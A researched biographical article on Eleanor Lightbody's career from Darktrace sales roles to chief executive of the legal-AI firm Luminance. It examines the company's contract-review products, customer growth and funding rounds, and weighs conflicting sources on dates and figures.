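# Eleanor Lightbody: from Darktrace to chief executive of Luminance

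## Education and commercial work at Darktrace, to 2020

Eleanor Lightbody is the chief executive of Luminance, a British company whose artificial intelligence (AI) software reads, drafts and negotiates contracts. She named the chip maker AMD and the logistics group DHL as customers in a podcast interview, Next Gen Builders' *When AI Meets Legal feat. Eleanor Lightbody, CEO of Luminance*. She has run Luminance since early 2021 and worked until then for Darktrace, a cyber-security company. The investment firm Invoke Capital was an early backer of both companies. Lightbody appears as Eleanor Weaver in sources up to about 2022.

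### Education

According to her biography on The Org, a site that publishes companies' organisation charts, Lightbody studied Geography and Spanish at the University of Exeter and then took a postgraduate diploma in business management at the University of Cape Town. An older biography, which the event organiser Naseba published while she was Darktrace's Director for Africa, instead lists a master's degree in commerce from Cape Town and does not mention Exeter. South Africa ranks a postgraduate diploma one level below a master's.

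In *Building AI That Sells*, an interview with a partner at the Seattle venture capital firm Madrona, she recalled joining Darktrace "fresh out of a post-grad", which fits either qualification. The Org's version is more likely, though only a university record would settle it. It is more specific, and an event organiser could more easily have turned a business diploma into a master's in commerce than the reverse.

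Lightbody considered doing an MBA about six years before the Next Gen Builders interview, so probably around 2019. A mentor pointed out that she already worked at a fast-growing company and advised her, if she wanted more experience, to do the same thing again somewhere else.

### Mike Lynch and Invoke Capital

Lightbody had several job offers when she chose Darktrace. She told Madrona she was drawn partly by its "seasoned investors", who had already built established companies. The best known was Mike Lynch, founder of the software company Autonomy. Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought Autonomy for $10 billion in 2011 and soon wrote off $8.8 billion of that, according to Freetrade's *Darktrace IPO*. HP accused Lynch and other Autonomy executives of falsifying the accounts and exaggerating what the technology could do, and US prosecutors brought fraud charges. A San Francisco jury acquitted Lynch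 in June 2024, and he died two months later when the yacht *Bayesian* sank off Sicily.

Lynch had set up Invoke in 2012 with colleagues from earlier ventures. Invoke Capital's *AT THE HEART OF EUROPEAN TECHNOLOGY*, the firm's description of itself, says it differed from a traditional venture capital fund by making a small number of investments and working with each company from day to day. Darktrace was its first investment. IBTimes UK's *Creating Darktrace*, a first-person account from 2021 that is evidently Lynch's, traces the idea to a problem at the BBC, where Lynch sat on the board. Some BBC staff were looking up celebrities' salaries and leaking them to the press, and defences that keep strangers out of a network don't stop people who already have a login.

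Invoke's incubator, DVL, put together a team to build something that would. Jack Stockdale, who had been chief architect of Autonomy's main software according to Darktrace's *Executive Team* page, led the technical work. Poppy Gustafsson, once an accountant at one of Lynch's companies, also joined DVL and later became Darktrace's chief executive. Invoke spun Darktrace off in the spring of 2013. At first Invoke's people ran the business while the developers wrote the software, and the newcomers learned management by working beside them. Invoke then gradually withdrew, and according to Lynch, Darktrace was "plotting its own course" by 2015.

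The separation took longer than that. GlobalCapital's *Governance concerns won't derail Darktrace's IPO* reports that Invoke provided support services to Darktrace, which promised to end them only in time for its stock market listing in April 2021. Freetrade adds that Lynch still owned about 20% of Darktrace through Invoke and had received multi-million-pound fees for advice. In 2018, while Lightbody worked at Darktrace, US authorities subpoenaed the company for information about Invoke, and it complied.

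Under this arrangement, an employee's good record at one Invoke company was visible to the people behind the others. The trade site Artificial Lawyer, in its report on Lightbody's move to Luminance, *Luminance Names Eleanor Weaver as New CEO, Jason Brennan Leaves* (2021), remarked that the Invoke businesses seemed to "blur together" in their London office, at least from the outside.

Other investors put money into Darktrace through funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares at a price agreed with the buyers. If investors value a company at $90 million and put in $10 million, they own a tenth of a company now worth $100 million, and the earlier owners keep nine-tenths. Companies usually letter the rounds in order, as Series A, Series B and so on. The size of a round shows how much investors were willing to stake on a company's future, not its sales.

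Invoke first invested in Darktrace in September 2013. Unquote's *VC-backed Darktrace lists on the LSE* (2021) records an $18 million round in March 2015, which Invoke led with Hoxton Ventures and Talis. The private equity group KKR led a $65 million round in 2016, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. Tech City News' *Darktrace CEO Poppy Gustafsson on how to raise $104.5m* reported that Darktrace had raised $104.5 million in total and employed 350 people by December of that year.

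### What Darktrace sold

Much security software of the period relied on signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks, so it missed new ones. By contrast, in an announcement for the South African market, Darktrace (2015) described its main product, the Enterprise Immune System, as software that watches the traffic in a customer's network around the clock, learns a "pattern of life" for every device and user, and flags behaviour that falls outside it. The learning is unsupervised, meaning that nobody has to give the software labelled examples of attacks.

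Darktrace's *Invoke Capital makes first investment in fundamental cyber security technology* (2013) names the underlying mathematics as recursive Bayesian estimation. The software keeps a running estimate of how probable each kind of behaviour is and revises it with every new observation. For example, if a payroll clerk's computer that usually exchanges a few files a day with two servers starts sending gigabytes abroad at three in the morning, the software calculates that this is very improbable and raises an alert, even if no one has seen the attack before. From 2016 Darktrace also sold Antigena, an add-on that could act against an attack in progress without waiting for a person.

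The method has weaknesses that a salesperson would have had to explain to customers. Unusual behaviour is often innocent (the clerk may have started a backup), and the software can treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder was already active while it was learning. In a 2017 announcement about its progress in South Africa, Darktrace said it had detected more than 48,000 serious attacks across some 3,000 deployments, or about 16 per deployment, but it gave no number for false alarms.

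### Opening the African market

Lightbody recalls that Darktrace had about 50 employees worldwide, with a handful in London, when she joined. Madrona's interviewer described her as a former account manager there, and she told Next Gen Builders that her skills were originally "distribution and sales". Her first large assignment was Africa, where she was Darktrace's first employee and set up an office in South Africa. Naseba dates the start of those operations to June 2016.

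In October 2015 Darktrace signed a partnership with Blue Turtle Technologies, a South African supplier of security products, to deliver its software locally. Airlink, a regional airline, became the first customer in the country in May 2016 and was the only one announced when Lightbody started a month later. By the end of July 2017, when SecurityBrief UK's *Darktrace continues push in South Africa after signing on major clients* (2017) appeared, Darktrace's South African customers included the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr and the retailers Massmart and Lewis Group. Lightbody's territory grew to include the rest of Africa and then, for a while, the Middle East.

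According to Naseba's biography, she had increased total contract value twentyfold since June 2016. Total contract value is the sum that customers have committed to pay over the whole length of their contracts, so a three-year deal counts for three times its annual price. The biography gives neither the starting figure nor the final one, so the size of the increase in dollars is unknown. African contracts could have grown from $100,000 to $2 million, or from $1 million to $20 million. A company profile from the NOAH Conference, apparently of 2018, put Darktrace's contracts worldwide at $400 million, so Africa's share would have been 0.5% in the first case and 5% in the second. A low starting figure is more likely, because the only announced African customer in May 2016 was an airline.

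Naseba's text mentions more than 5,000 deployments worldwide. Darktrace had about 3,000 in July 2017 and 7,000 in the NOAH profile, which suggests that the twentyfold rise took between one and two years. That is fast, but other young regions of the company were also growing fast. Darktrace (2017) reported 500% growth, a sixfold increase, in a single year in Asia Pacific, which already had more than 500 deployments. Two years at that pace would have multiplied contract value by 36.

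The named customers are better evidence than the multiple. Large South African companies bought the product within about 14 months of Lightbody's arrival, in a country where Darktrace had previously had no office. The announcements don't show how much of the selling was done by Lightbody and how much by Blue Turtle. Darktrace's spokesman in them was Nick Trim, its managing director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

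Lightbody made the case for Darktrace's product in May 2017, when she spoke as the company's country manager at a security conference in Midrand, near Johannesburg. According to Rawlins (2017), in *AI, machine learning needed to combat modern threats*, she argued that older security controls kept falling behind because the threats kept changing, and that the danger was already inside company networks. She said cloud services and internet-connected devices made things worse, and that manufacturers were rushing such devices to market with little or no thought for security during development. She concluded that no security team, whatever its size, could keep up with attacks by machines, so companies needed AI in their defences.

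The argument about connected devices is specific and does not depend on which product one buys. The rest closely follows Darktrace's standard pitch. Gustafsson had told Tech City News five months earlier that the company assumes its customers "are already infiltrated", and the 2013 announcement of Invoke's investment rested on the same premise. Lightbody also claimed that the alerts could prevent attacks before they happen, which is hard to reconcile with a method that detects abnormal activity only once it has occurred. Peter Alberts, an IT executive at Massmart, was more careful that July, saying that Massmart could now expect an alert before an attack had done damage.

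### Industrial systems, and the dates of her posts

Lightbody's last job at Darktrace concerned the computers that run power stations and factories. These industrial control systems open valves and start motors, so an attacker who gets into one can stop production or damage equipment as well as steal data. Operators also tend to keep the systems for decades and are reluctant to halt them for security updates, so software that only monitors network traffic is attractive. Darktrace launched a version of its product for these networks, the Industrial Immune System, in 2015, and announced a separate business unit, Darktrace Industrial, on 7 November 2017 (Darktrace, 2017).

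Lightbody became the unit's global head. Her biographies differ on how long she held the post. *Eleanor Weaver*, a speaker page from the conference organiser IQPC, gives six years and places the African job before that. The Org gives "nearly two years".

Lightbody cannot have led Darktrace's industrial unit for six years. Artificial Lawyer wrote in April 2021 that she had joined Luminance "a couple of months ago", so she left Darktrace in about February. Even if she had led the unit since its creation, she would have done so for only three years and three months. The shorter figure fits the other evidence. It puts the start of the job in about spring 2019, which leaves time for the African and Middle Eastern roles that she says came before it. MIT Technology Review and Law360's *Luminance CEO On What Lawyers Get Wrong About AI* also place her work in Africa before the industrial role.

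The six years probably cover her whole time at Darktrace and were later applied by mistake to her final title alone. If so, she would have joined around the beginning of 2015. A staff of 50 is plausible for that date, given that the company had 350 in December 2016, although Naseba's description of her as arriving "shortly after the company was founded in 2013" would be imprecise.

Less is known about what she did in the industrial post than about her work in Africa. She told Madrona that she ran a global division for the security of national critical infrastructure, and told Next Gen Builders that she looked after a global product. She gave neither of them a sales figure or the size of her team, and Artificial Lawyer called her only a "divisional director". The job took her from selling in one region to being responsible for one product line worldwide. She left about two months before Darktrace's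 shares began trading in London, by which time the company employed more than 1,500 people.

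## Luminance's Cambridge origins and Lightbody's appointment, 2015 to 2021

Luminance was a little over five years old when Lightbody joined. According to the investment research firm Contrary Research, two Cambridge-trained mathematicians, Adam Guthrie and Graham Sills, founded it in 2015. Guthrie had led product development at the technology firms Aurasma and Neurence, and Sills had a doctorate in computational number theory. They had worked together on augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a view of the real world, and tried to get it running on early iPhones. They turned to law after watching friends at large firms spend nights marking up contracts by hand.

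Other accounts credit a wider group. McNicol's *Legal tech focus*, a late-2018 profile in the magazine Legal Business, credits the AI to a team under James Loxam, the chief technology officer, and mentions neither Guthrie nor Sills. Invoke Capital's *Luminance* names Invoke as a founder alongside the mathematicians. These versions are compatible if Invoke built the business around a technical group that Loxam headed and that included Guthrie and Sills. The official register is consistent with this. Companies House's *LUMINANCE TECHNOLOGIES LTD* lists a chartered accountant, Elizabeth Harris, as the first director, from November 2015, and does not list either mathematician as a director.

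### What the early product did

Luminance first sold its software for due diligence, the review of a company's contracts and records before someone buys the company. The seller puts the documents in a shared store called a data room, and the buyer's lawyers search them for terms that could cost their client money. A typical example is a change-of-control clause, which may let a supplier or landlord end a contract if the company is sold. A large data room can hold thousands of contracts, so lawyers with a deadline often read only a sample and may miss an important clause.

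The software began by converting the uploaded documents into text and sorting them. The law firm Sorainen tried it on a live deal with more than 600 documents in English, Spanish and the three Baltic languages, and it sorted them by language, document type and clause type. Sills had found general-purpose language software too imprecise for legal text, so he wrote an algorithm that searched for the typical wording of each kind of clause. It linked every result to its source passage so that a lawyer could check the original.

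When a lawyer then tagged a clause, the software suggested statistically similar ones in the data room and refined its model of the concept each time the lawyer accepted or rejected a suggestion. Luminance (2021) gives the example of JAP, a small law firm that tagged a single clause about "charges" in Spanish and had the tag applied to similar clauses throughout the project. A search for fixed phrases would do worse because the wording of clauses varies. In Singapore, for instance, a change-of-control clause is often called "change of constitution".

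Luminance's software also flagged anomalies, such as a missing page or a clause worded differently from the others. The law firm Dentons used it to review more than 150 property agreements during the pandemic. On the first day, it found an unexpected force majeure clause (one that releases the parties from their obligations after an extraordinary event) that nullified the agreements. Luminance said this saved ten hours.

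The approach resembled Darktrace's, and both companies advertised the same mathematics, recursive Bayesian estimation, though their shared backer may explain that as much as the code does. Judging legal meaning by statistical similarity is risky, because two clauses that differ only by a "not" are almost identical in wording but opposite in meaning. According to Contrary Research, Luminance became much better at telling such pairs apart after it adopted transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

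### Slaughter and May's test and its stake

The founders had a prototype in 2015 and demonstrated it to law firms the next year. Slaughter and May, one of London's elite "Magic Circle" firms, tested it by having one team use Luminance while another worked in the usual way. McNicol reports that the Luminance team was at least as accurate and took half the time, with no training beforehand. The firm's lawyers then helped shape the product. Early law-firm customers also let Luminance train its AI on some of their contracts, according to Fortune (2024).

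McNicol gives neither the number of documents in the test nor the errors each team made, and the firm that ran it later came to own part of the company. BAHR, an Oslo law firm, gave a smaller figure, a 30% saving in review time. That is probably closer to what an ordinary customer could expect, although Luminance chose to print it in its prospectus.

Legal IT Insider's *Slaughter and May* revealed that Slaughter and May's partners held 5% of Luminance, received in return for their lawyers' work. A rival vendor had complained that Luminance was not open enough about the stake. A recent press release had described Slaughter and May only as a "client", and a partner at another firm that had signed up after a sales pitch did not know about the stake. Luminance replied that anyone could find it in the public register. That was true, but a buyer who took Slaughter and May's custom as an independent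 endorsement would have had no reason to look there.

Some observers told McNicol that the stake also put other leading firms off, but Luminance denied this. In late 2018 only two of the UK's top 12 firms, Slaughter and May and Eversheds Sutherland, had publicly said they used the product, and in the United States Eversheds still relied mainly on a competitor, Kira Systems.

### Invoke's part and the funding rounds

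Slaughter and May's *Luminance launches with backing of Invoke Capital* (2016) announced the product and Invoke's investment on 14 September. Lynch and Vanessa Colomar, a partner at Invoke, had become directors of Luminance the day before. The company also shared Invoke's London office, so it started under the same close supervision as Darktrace.

Luminance and its backers announced four investments before Lightbody arrived:

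| Announced | Amount | Investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | about $3 million | Invoke Capital | not given |
| December 2016 | not disclosed | Talis Capital | over $20 million |
| November 2017 (Series A) | $10 million | Talis Capital (lead), Invoke Capital, Slaughter and May | $50 million |
| February 2019 | $10 million | Invoke Capital, Talis Capital, Slaughter and May (no lead named) | $100 million |

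The first amount is the least certain. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Co. Luminance Receives New Investment, Values at Over $20m* (2016) takes it from the database Crunchbase and attributes it to Invoke alone, whereas McNicol describes an initial round of $3 million in which Invoke took part. McNicol also gives a total of $13 million raised by late 2018. The first round and the Series A make up that whole total, so Talis's December 2016 investment was either small or already included in the $3 million. On these figures, Luminance had raised about $23 million by 2019. The Global Legal Post's *Deloitte steps up legal push with hire of Luminance chief executive* gives the 2019 amount and valuation in pounds, but this is evidently a mistake, since Luminance (2019) gave both in dollars.

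The valuation doubled in the 14 months after Luminance (2017) announced the Series A. But all three investors in the 2019 round already owned shares, so no new investor had agreed to that price. Kira, by contrast, had raised $50 million from an outside private equity firm in September 2018, more than twice what Luminance had raised in total. Luminance was making a loss at the time and did not disclose its sales.

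### From Foges to Brennan to Lightbody

The first chief executive was Emily Foges, who joined in early 2016 after a mutual contact introduced her to Lynch. She had no legal background but had spent 20 years helping merged companies combine their businesses, so she knew due diligence from the client's side. One investor told her that ten customers by the end of 2017 would be enough, and she reached 50.

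Luminance (2020) announced on 20 May 2020 that Foges was leaving and that Jason Brennan would be acting chief executive. She went to Deloitte's legal business, which had first approached her in 2019. In Artificial Lawyer's *Emily Foges Leaves Luminance For Deloitte Legal* (2020), she denied that Luminance was in any difficulty and said the market among companies' in-house legal teams was huge and largely untapped. According to Legal IT Insider's *Deloitte hires Emily Foges to head legal managed services*, Brennan had joined from the legal services company Epiq in June 2019 to run the Americas. He led Luminance from New York and expected its next phase of growth to come from the United States.

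Lightbody joined Luminance from outside the company, and her first title was general manager. Luminance (2021) announced on 26 January that she would join in that role, and still used the title in an interview with her published on 5 February. On 13 April, Artificial Lawyer reported that she was chief executive, that she had joined a couple of months earlier "without much publicity", and that Brennan had left. Luminance (2021) quoted her as chief executive in a press release on 19 April.

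In Conventus Law's *LegalTech Soapbox* (2023), Lightbody said she joined "as CEO in January 2021". Documents from the time are better evidence for her title, though she may well have run the company from the start. Artificial Lawyer reported that Brennan stayed for one year and nine months, which would be from June 2019 to about March 2021. Lightbody therefore probably took the title that month, four and a half years after the product's launch. NAM (2021), an American arbitration and mediation company, announced Brennan as its chief executive on 4 May.

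Lightbody became a registered director of Luminance Technologies Ltd on 11 March 2024, three years after she became chief executive. The delay does not mean she had less authority before then, because neither Foges nor Brennan was ever a registered director. Until 2024 the board consisted of investors and their associates, and the chief executive reported to it but was not a member.

The February interview also clarifies the dates of Lightbody's earlier career (Luminance, 2021). She said she joined Darktrace in 2015, spent a year in its UK office and two and a half years running its Africa business, and then took over its industrial product, which was growing 112% a year when she left.

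### The company she took over

Luminance had more than 230 customer organisations in May 2020 and more than 300 in January 2021. It reported a 40% rise over 2020, which implies about 215 at the start of that year. Most of the growth therefore came after Foges left and before Lightbody arrived. The pandemic helped, because companies needed to know which contracts they could still enforce or get out of.

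A 40% rise was still slow by Luminance's standards. The company had reported growth of more than 150% in 2018, which would have taken it from about 50 customers to 125. It then added about 90 in 2019 and 85 in 2020, so it was winning roughly the same number of new customers each year while the percentage fell. In February, Lightbody said she wanted to keep adding customers "at this rate". That was a harder target than it sounds, because 40% growth from 300 customers would mean adding 120.

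Artificial Lawyer thought the product good but noted, without giving figures, that a number of clients "don't use it as much as they could". It expected Lightbody to concentrate on the problem. Under the 2018 prices McNicol describes, law firms paid each month for every gigabyte of documents they uploaded, while in-house teams paid an annual subscription. A law firm that signed up and then left the software idle would therefore have counted as a customer but brought in very little revenue.

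This makes Lightbody's first stated aims look sensible. She told the February interviewer that her main task was growth and that she particularly wanted "corporate legal teams using Luminance more". She also said lawyers still needed to learn how the software built on the way they already worked. More use by corporate teams would bring in steadier income, and educating lawyers would help reach clients who had bought the product but hardly used it. She acknowledged that the pandemic had made customers careful with money, but argued that this favoured a product that saved time.

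Luminance was pursuing corporate customers before Lightbody became chief executive. It launched a product for in-house teams in June 2018, and Foges told McNicol that year that landing big corporate clients was the next milestone. Luminance now claims in *Our technology* that it worked "exclusively with top law firms" for its first five years on the market, but the 2018 product contradicts this. Its January 2021 announcement also mentions the in-house team of a large British supermarket as a customer. Law firms were still the majority of its customers, the company told the news site TechRound in 2021, so Lightbody had taken on a plan that her predecessors had not finished.

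In April Luminance told Artificial Lawyer that she had "already achieved our best quarter in the company's history". She can have had little to do with that, because she had been there for about two months. Foges had said in 2018 that some customers took up to 15 months to decide, so many of the contracts signed that quarter must have been under discussion before she arrived.

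## New customers and two large funding rounds, 2021 to February 2025

On 27 May 2021, four months after announcing Lightbody's arrival, Luminance (2021) launched Luminance Corporate, a version of its software for in-house legal teams. These teams have to read, amend and return a steady flow of unsigned contracts, whereas due diligence deals with signed ones.

### From law firms to companies

Lightbody's reason for the change was that some companies were already using Luminance this way. At the launch she pointed to the growing number of in-house teams among its customers and called a product for them "the natural next step". In Contrary Research's fuller version of her explanation, corporate customers were putting all kinds of contracts into a system meant for acquisitions because they had nothing else that would take their contracts and answer questions about them immediately.

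There was also an economic reason. Many law firms bill by the hour. A firm that charges £300 an hour earns £30,000 from a 100-hour review, and software that halves the time also halves that income unless the firm finds other work for its lawyers. A company pays its own lawyers a salary, so it benefits from any time they save. Contrary Research cites 2025 surveys in which 79% of corporate legal departments expected more work and 67% expected their teams to stay the same size or shrink. Lightbody had made a similar case in January 2023, when Luminance (2023) quoted her as saying that the economic downturn would give legal teams more cancelled contracts and redundancies to handle while they were under pressure to control costs.

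The billing argument does not apply to every law firm. White & Case and Clifford Chance were still customers in February 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *Luminance raises $75m in Series C funding*, and Clyde & Co had taken out a seven-figure subscription to automate its claims handling. In an interview with Brice (2024), in *Luminance debuts AI assistant for lawyers*, Lightbody called law firms "gatekeepers of the data" and said their clients would often use the same software.

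Lightbody changed the sales team as well as the product. She told Madrona that Luminance's salespeople were former lawyers when she arrived, and that she preferred to hire graduates and train them. She asked the teams how many cold calls they made and free trials they ran, and she promoted two young account executives although some colleagues thought them too inexperienced. She said that companies bought faster than law firms, but did not say how long they took. Foges had said that some customers took 15 months.

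Luminance grew from more than 300 customers in January 2021 to over 700 in February 2025. It added about 100 a year, only slightly more than the 85 to 90 a year it was adding before Lightbody joined. Its customer count grew by an average of about 24% a year, well short of the 40% she had hoped to maintain.

Revenue seems to have grown faster than the customer count. In April 2024 Luminance said its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had risen about fivefold in two years, but it did not give the amount. The number of customers rose from 400 to 600 in that time, so if the fivefold figure covered the whole company, the average customer was paying more than three times as much as before. The figure may instead have covered only Corporate, as a similar claim did the following January.

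Luminance published clearer figures in February 2025. Over two years, the number of Corporate customers had grown fivefold and the product's recurring revenue sixfold. Revenue per customer had therefore risen by only about 20%, and most of the growth came from signing up more companies. Luminance's total customer count rose by about 200 over the same period. If all the new Corporate customers were new to Luminance and no customers left, Corporate went from about 50 customers to about 250. The numbers would be higher if existing customers switched to Corporate from older products.

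Luminance also reported that adoption of Corporate grew tenfold during 2022. If Corporate had about 50 customers at the end of that year, it would have had about five at the start. That is plausible, because Corporate was fully released only in March 2022, when Luminance (2022) named Ferrero, Tesco and Liberty Mutual among its users.

### How the software handles a confidentiality agreement

Companies often sign a confidentiality agreement before they do business, promising to keep secret what they learn about each other. A supplier might send a company a draft agreement with a term of ten years when the company's policy is to accept no more than three.

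With the 2021 version of Corporate, the company's lawyer opened the draft in Microsoft Word, and the software compared each clause with wording the company had accepted before. It coloured acceptable clauses green, those worth a look amber and those that broke the company's rules red, as Luminance's *Milestones in Machine Learning* (2021) explains. The ten-year clause would be red. The lawyer could then call up similar clauses from the company's earlier contracts. If the supplier sent back a new draft, the software could also find changes the supplier had made without turning on Word's change tracking.

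Later versions did more of the lawyer's work. On 11 May 2023 Luminance (2023) announced Ask Lumi, a chatbot that answers questions about the contract open in Word. The software could also propose replacement wording, but the lawyer still had to accept or reject it one clause at a time. AMD asked for a button that would rewrite the whole contract. Lightbody told Madrona that the first few versions got it wrong, and that AMD was patient because Luminance had presented them as experiments. The button, called Auto Mark-Up, was available by April 2024. In the example, it would change ten years to three and correct any other clause that broke the company's rules.

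On 7 November 2023, Luminance demonstrated Autopilot by having two AIs, each representing one company, take turns amending a confidentiality agreement until they agreed (Luminance, 2023). Each AI worked from its own company's past agreements and preferred terms. CNBC reported that the negotiation took minutes and that people were needed only to sign the agreement (reposted by Practice Source as *An AI just negotiated a contract for the first time ever*).

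Luminance's software negotiated for both sides, so the demonstration showed that the steps could run without a person, but not that the software could get good terms from a different opponent. It also previewed a product that most customers could not yet use. A later version, called Autonomous Negotiation, was still in testing with selected customers, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Luminance upgrades world-first AI-powered contract negotiation tool*.

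On 22 October 2024, Luminance announced an assistant called Agent Lumi. It was an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with several steps instead of only answering questions. In Luminance's example, a sales representative asks it to mark up an incoming confidentiality agreement and get any required approvals. The agent edits the draft to company standards, seeks the approvals, summarises the changes and produces a version for the other side. The user can inspect each step. Luminance defined an agent as a system that needs no human oversight, yet it told Brice that a person is still liable for any mistake. In practice, then, someone has to check the work. Only selected customers had access at first.

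Luminance launched Lumi Go on 11 December 2024, extending its software to the other party in a contract negotiation (Luminance, 2024). A customer sends its own draft to a supplier, who gets a reduced version of Luminance inside Word. If the supplier changes a period from three years to ten, the software warns that the customer will probably refuse and suggests wording the customer is more likely to accept, which the supplier can insert with one click.

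This saves rounds of emails, but the supplier also learns something about how far the company will go. A supplier who knows that five years would be acceptable has little reason to settle for three. The supplier is also taking drafting suggestions from the other side's software. Neither problem matters much in a routine agreement. A lawyer at the security company Proofpoint, whom Luminance quoted in support, recommended Lumi Go for "low-value, high volume contracts".

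Lightbody told Next Gen Builders that Hitachi, a customer, had cut the time it took to create a contract and get it signed from days to five minutes. Much of the earlier time was probably spent waiting for someone in the legal department to pick the contract up, so the saving in actual work would be smaller.

Other users were less satisfied. Sacra's *Implementation Burden Blocks Legal AI* describes an in-house lawyer at a healthcare company who found that Luminance took too much work to set up and that senior lawyers still had to check its unreliable output. This is one lawyer's experience, but it conflicts with Luminance's claim that Corporate worked "out-of-the-box", and a small team has few people to spare for setup. According to a review on the State Bar of Nevada's website, the product works only with Word, cannot check a contract against state law, and requires users to tag documents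 by hand because the AI cannot categorise them. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the automatic sorting in Sorainen's trial. The announcements of Autopilot, Agent Lumi and Lumi Go do not include error rates, which might settle how reliable the products are.

### The case for a specialised model

Luminance's products run on a large language model, a system that learns to interpret and produce text from a very large number of examples. Lightbody argued that lawyers need a model trained for their field. In April 2024 she told CNBC, whose report NBC Miami carried as *Mike Lynch-backed legal tech startup Luminance raises $40 million*, that specialised models were "absolutely key" in law because wrong answers are unacceptable there. Generative AI, she said, is meant to produce an answer whether or not it is right. She overstated the contrast, since Luminance's Ask Lumi was itself generative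 AI.

Her argument about data is better. She told Brice that a change-of-control clause might be written in 100 different ways and that there might always be another, so a model improves by seeing varied contracts as well as many of them. Luminance had access to such contracts through its early law-firm customers, and a rival starting later would have found them hard to obtain.

The figure usually given for this advantage is 150 million documents, but Luminance has described those documents in different ways. In April 2023 Lightbody told Conventus Law that the company had "analysed" that many, including emails and WhatsApp messages. By October 2024 Luminance was calling them "verified legal documents" to which the model "has been exposed", and Contrary Research writes that Luminance trained the model on them. Software can analyse a customer's emails without learning from them, so the figure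 is good evidence that customers used Luminance heavily but weaker evidence of how much legal text the model was trained on.

Luminance combines its own model with commercial and open-source models from other developers in what it calls a "Panel of Judges". Several models work on the same question, and another layer of software compares their answers. For example, two models might interpret the supplier's draft as lasting ten years from signature, and a third as lasting ten years from the last exchange of information. Because the answers differ, the software refers the question to the lawyer instead of picking one. Lightbody told Next Gen Builders that lawyers prefer a system that indicates when it is uncertain. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which can happen because developers train them on much of the same text.

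Contrary Research mainly objects that this arrangement is slow and expensive. A competitor such as Harvey, which builds on OpenAI's models, can use a better one as soon as OpenAI releases it. Luminance has to test the new model against its own and then check that the whole panel still works. Contrary cites estimates that a specialised model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) costs $20 million to $30 million to build. If general models keep getting better at legal reasoning, Luminance could be paying for an advantage it no longer has.

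Lightbody told Next Gen Builders that Luminance keeps a leaderboard of models for each task, and that when a better one comes out "we just rip and replace it". Asked whether it was really that simple, she said it was. She was not responding to Contrary, but her comments are the nearest thing to a reply, and they answer the point about speed, at least for the outside models.

It weakens her other argument, though. If Luminance can replace any model with a better general one, its own legal model matters only for the tasks it still does better, and she did not say which those were. Competitors would find it harder to copy the record of what each customer has agreed to and the software that checks new contracts against it. These are a reasonable basis for a business, but a different one from the specialised model Lightbody described to the press in 2024.

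### The Series B and Series C

Luminance had announced no new investment since February 2019, when it closed its Series B. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it held all of Luminance's money, and Lightbody had to call an investor at the weekend to say that the company might not be able to pay its staff in two months. Luminance got the money out, and she told Next Gen Builders that it now uses four banks.

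The terms of the two rounds come mainly from the company's announcements, with Luminance (2024) covering the first round. Legal IT Professionals' *Luminance Appoints Martina King as Chair Following a Landmark Year of Growth* lists GTM Capital as an additional Series B investor.

| | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2 April 2024 | 18 February 2025 |
| Amount | $40 million | $75 million |
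| Lead investor | March Capital | Point72 Private Investments |
| Other named investors | National Grid Partners, GTM Capital, Slaughter and May | Forestay Capital, RPS Ventures, Schroders Capital, March Capital, National Grid Partners, Slaughter and May |
| Stated purposes | growth worldwide, especially in the US | US growth; staff and offices in the US, Asia-Pacific and Europe; research in Cambridge; products for procurement and compliance |
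| US share of revenue | over a third | 40% |
| Customers | 600 | over 700 |
| Valuation | not disclosed | not disclosed |

New investors led both rounds, unlike the 2019 round. Lightbody told CNBC only that the Series B valued Luminance at a "significant premium" to its previous $100 million valuation. The company database Beauhurst lists an undated valuation of £309.91 million, alongside an office address that Luminance has used since January 2025. The Series C was worth £59 million at the exchange rate of the time. If Beauhurst's figure is the valuation just after that round, the Series C investors bought about 19% of the company.

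Luminance directed the money mainly to the United States. Its staff grew by 80% in 2024 to 250, according to Sifted's *Luminance raises $75m as it doubles down on AI agents* (2025), so it started the year with about 140 people. The North American team tripled, with new offices in Dallas, San Francisco and Toronto. Lightbody expected total staff to grow at about the same rate in 2025, and said the US would very soon provide half of Luminance's revenue.

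Sifted gives Luminance's total funding as $165 million, a figure that Kowatek's *Legal AI-startup Luminance, backed by the late Mike Lynch, raises $75M* (2025) attributes to the company. The announced rounds add up to about $27 million less. The Series B and C total $115 million, which leaves $50 million for everything before them, but the earlier rounds with published amounts total only $23 million. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Luminance Raise?* counts the same five rounds and reaches $138 million.

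Talis's undisclosed investment of December 2016, at a valuation of little more than $20 million, cannot explain the gap. Luminance more likely raised the money between 2019 and 2024 without announcing it. The Series B announcement refers to "National Grid Partners and other existing investors". Read literally, this means that National Grid Partners already held shares, though it appears in none of the earlier announced rounds. However, CNBC reported that Luminance had last raised external funds at the $100 million valuation. If so, the missing money probably came from existing shareholders.

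### Invoke's remaining stake and the new board

Invoke probably did not take part in the Series C. Contrary Research lists Invoke and Talis among the participants, but the announcement mentions neither. The announcement's list may be incomplete, since it describes the existing investors as "including" three names. However, besides Point72, Contrary names only Slaughter and May, Talis and Invoke, who were the three investors in the 2019 round, and it omits all the others that Luminance named. Contrary probably attached the 2019 investors to the wrong round.

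Lynch left the board on 4 February 2022 to concentrate on fighting extradition to the United States, as Artificial Lawyer's *Mike Lynch Steps Down From Luminance Board To Fight US Extradition* (2022) reported. Charlotte Golunski, a partner at Invoke, joined the board three days later. In April 2024 Lightbody told CNBC that Lynch had no day-to-day involvement in Luminance and that the US case against him was not creating uncertainty for the company.

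Invoke kept its link to the board after Lynch's death, and Companies House records still listed Golunski as a director in October 2025. The size of Invoke's shareholding is not public. British companies must register anyone who controls them, usually by holding more than 25% of the shares or votes. A July 2025 copy of Luminance's Companies House entry lists Lynch's widow, Angela Bacares, as a controller from April 2023, and ICP London Limited, which is probably an Invoke company, from September 2016. But the list includes past and current holders, so it does not show that either still held more than 25% after the two rounds.

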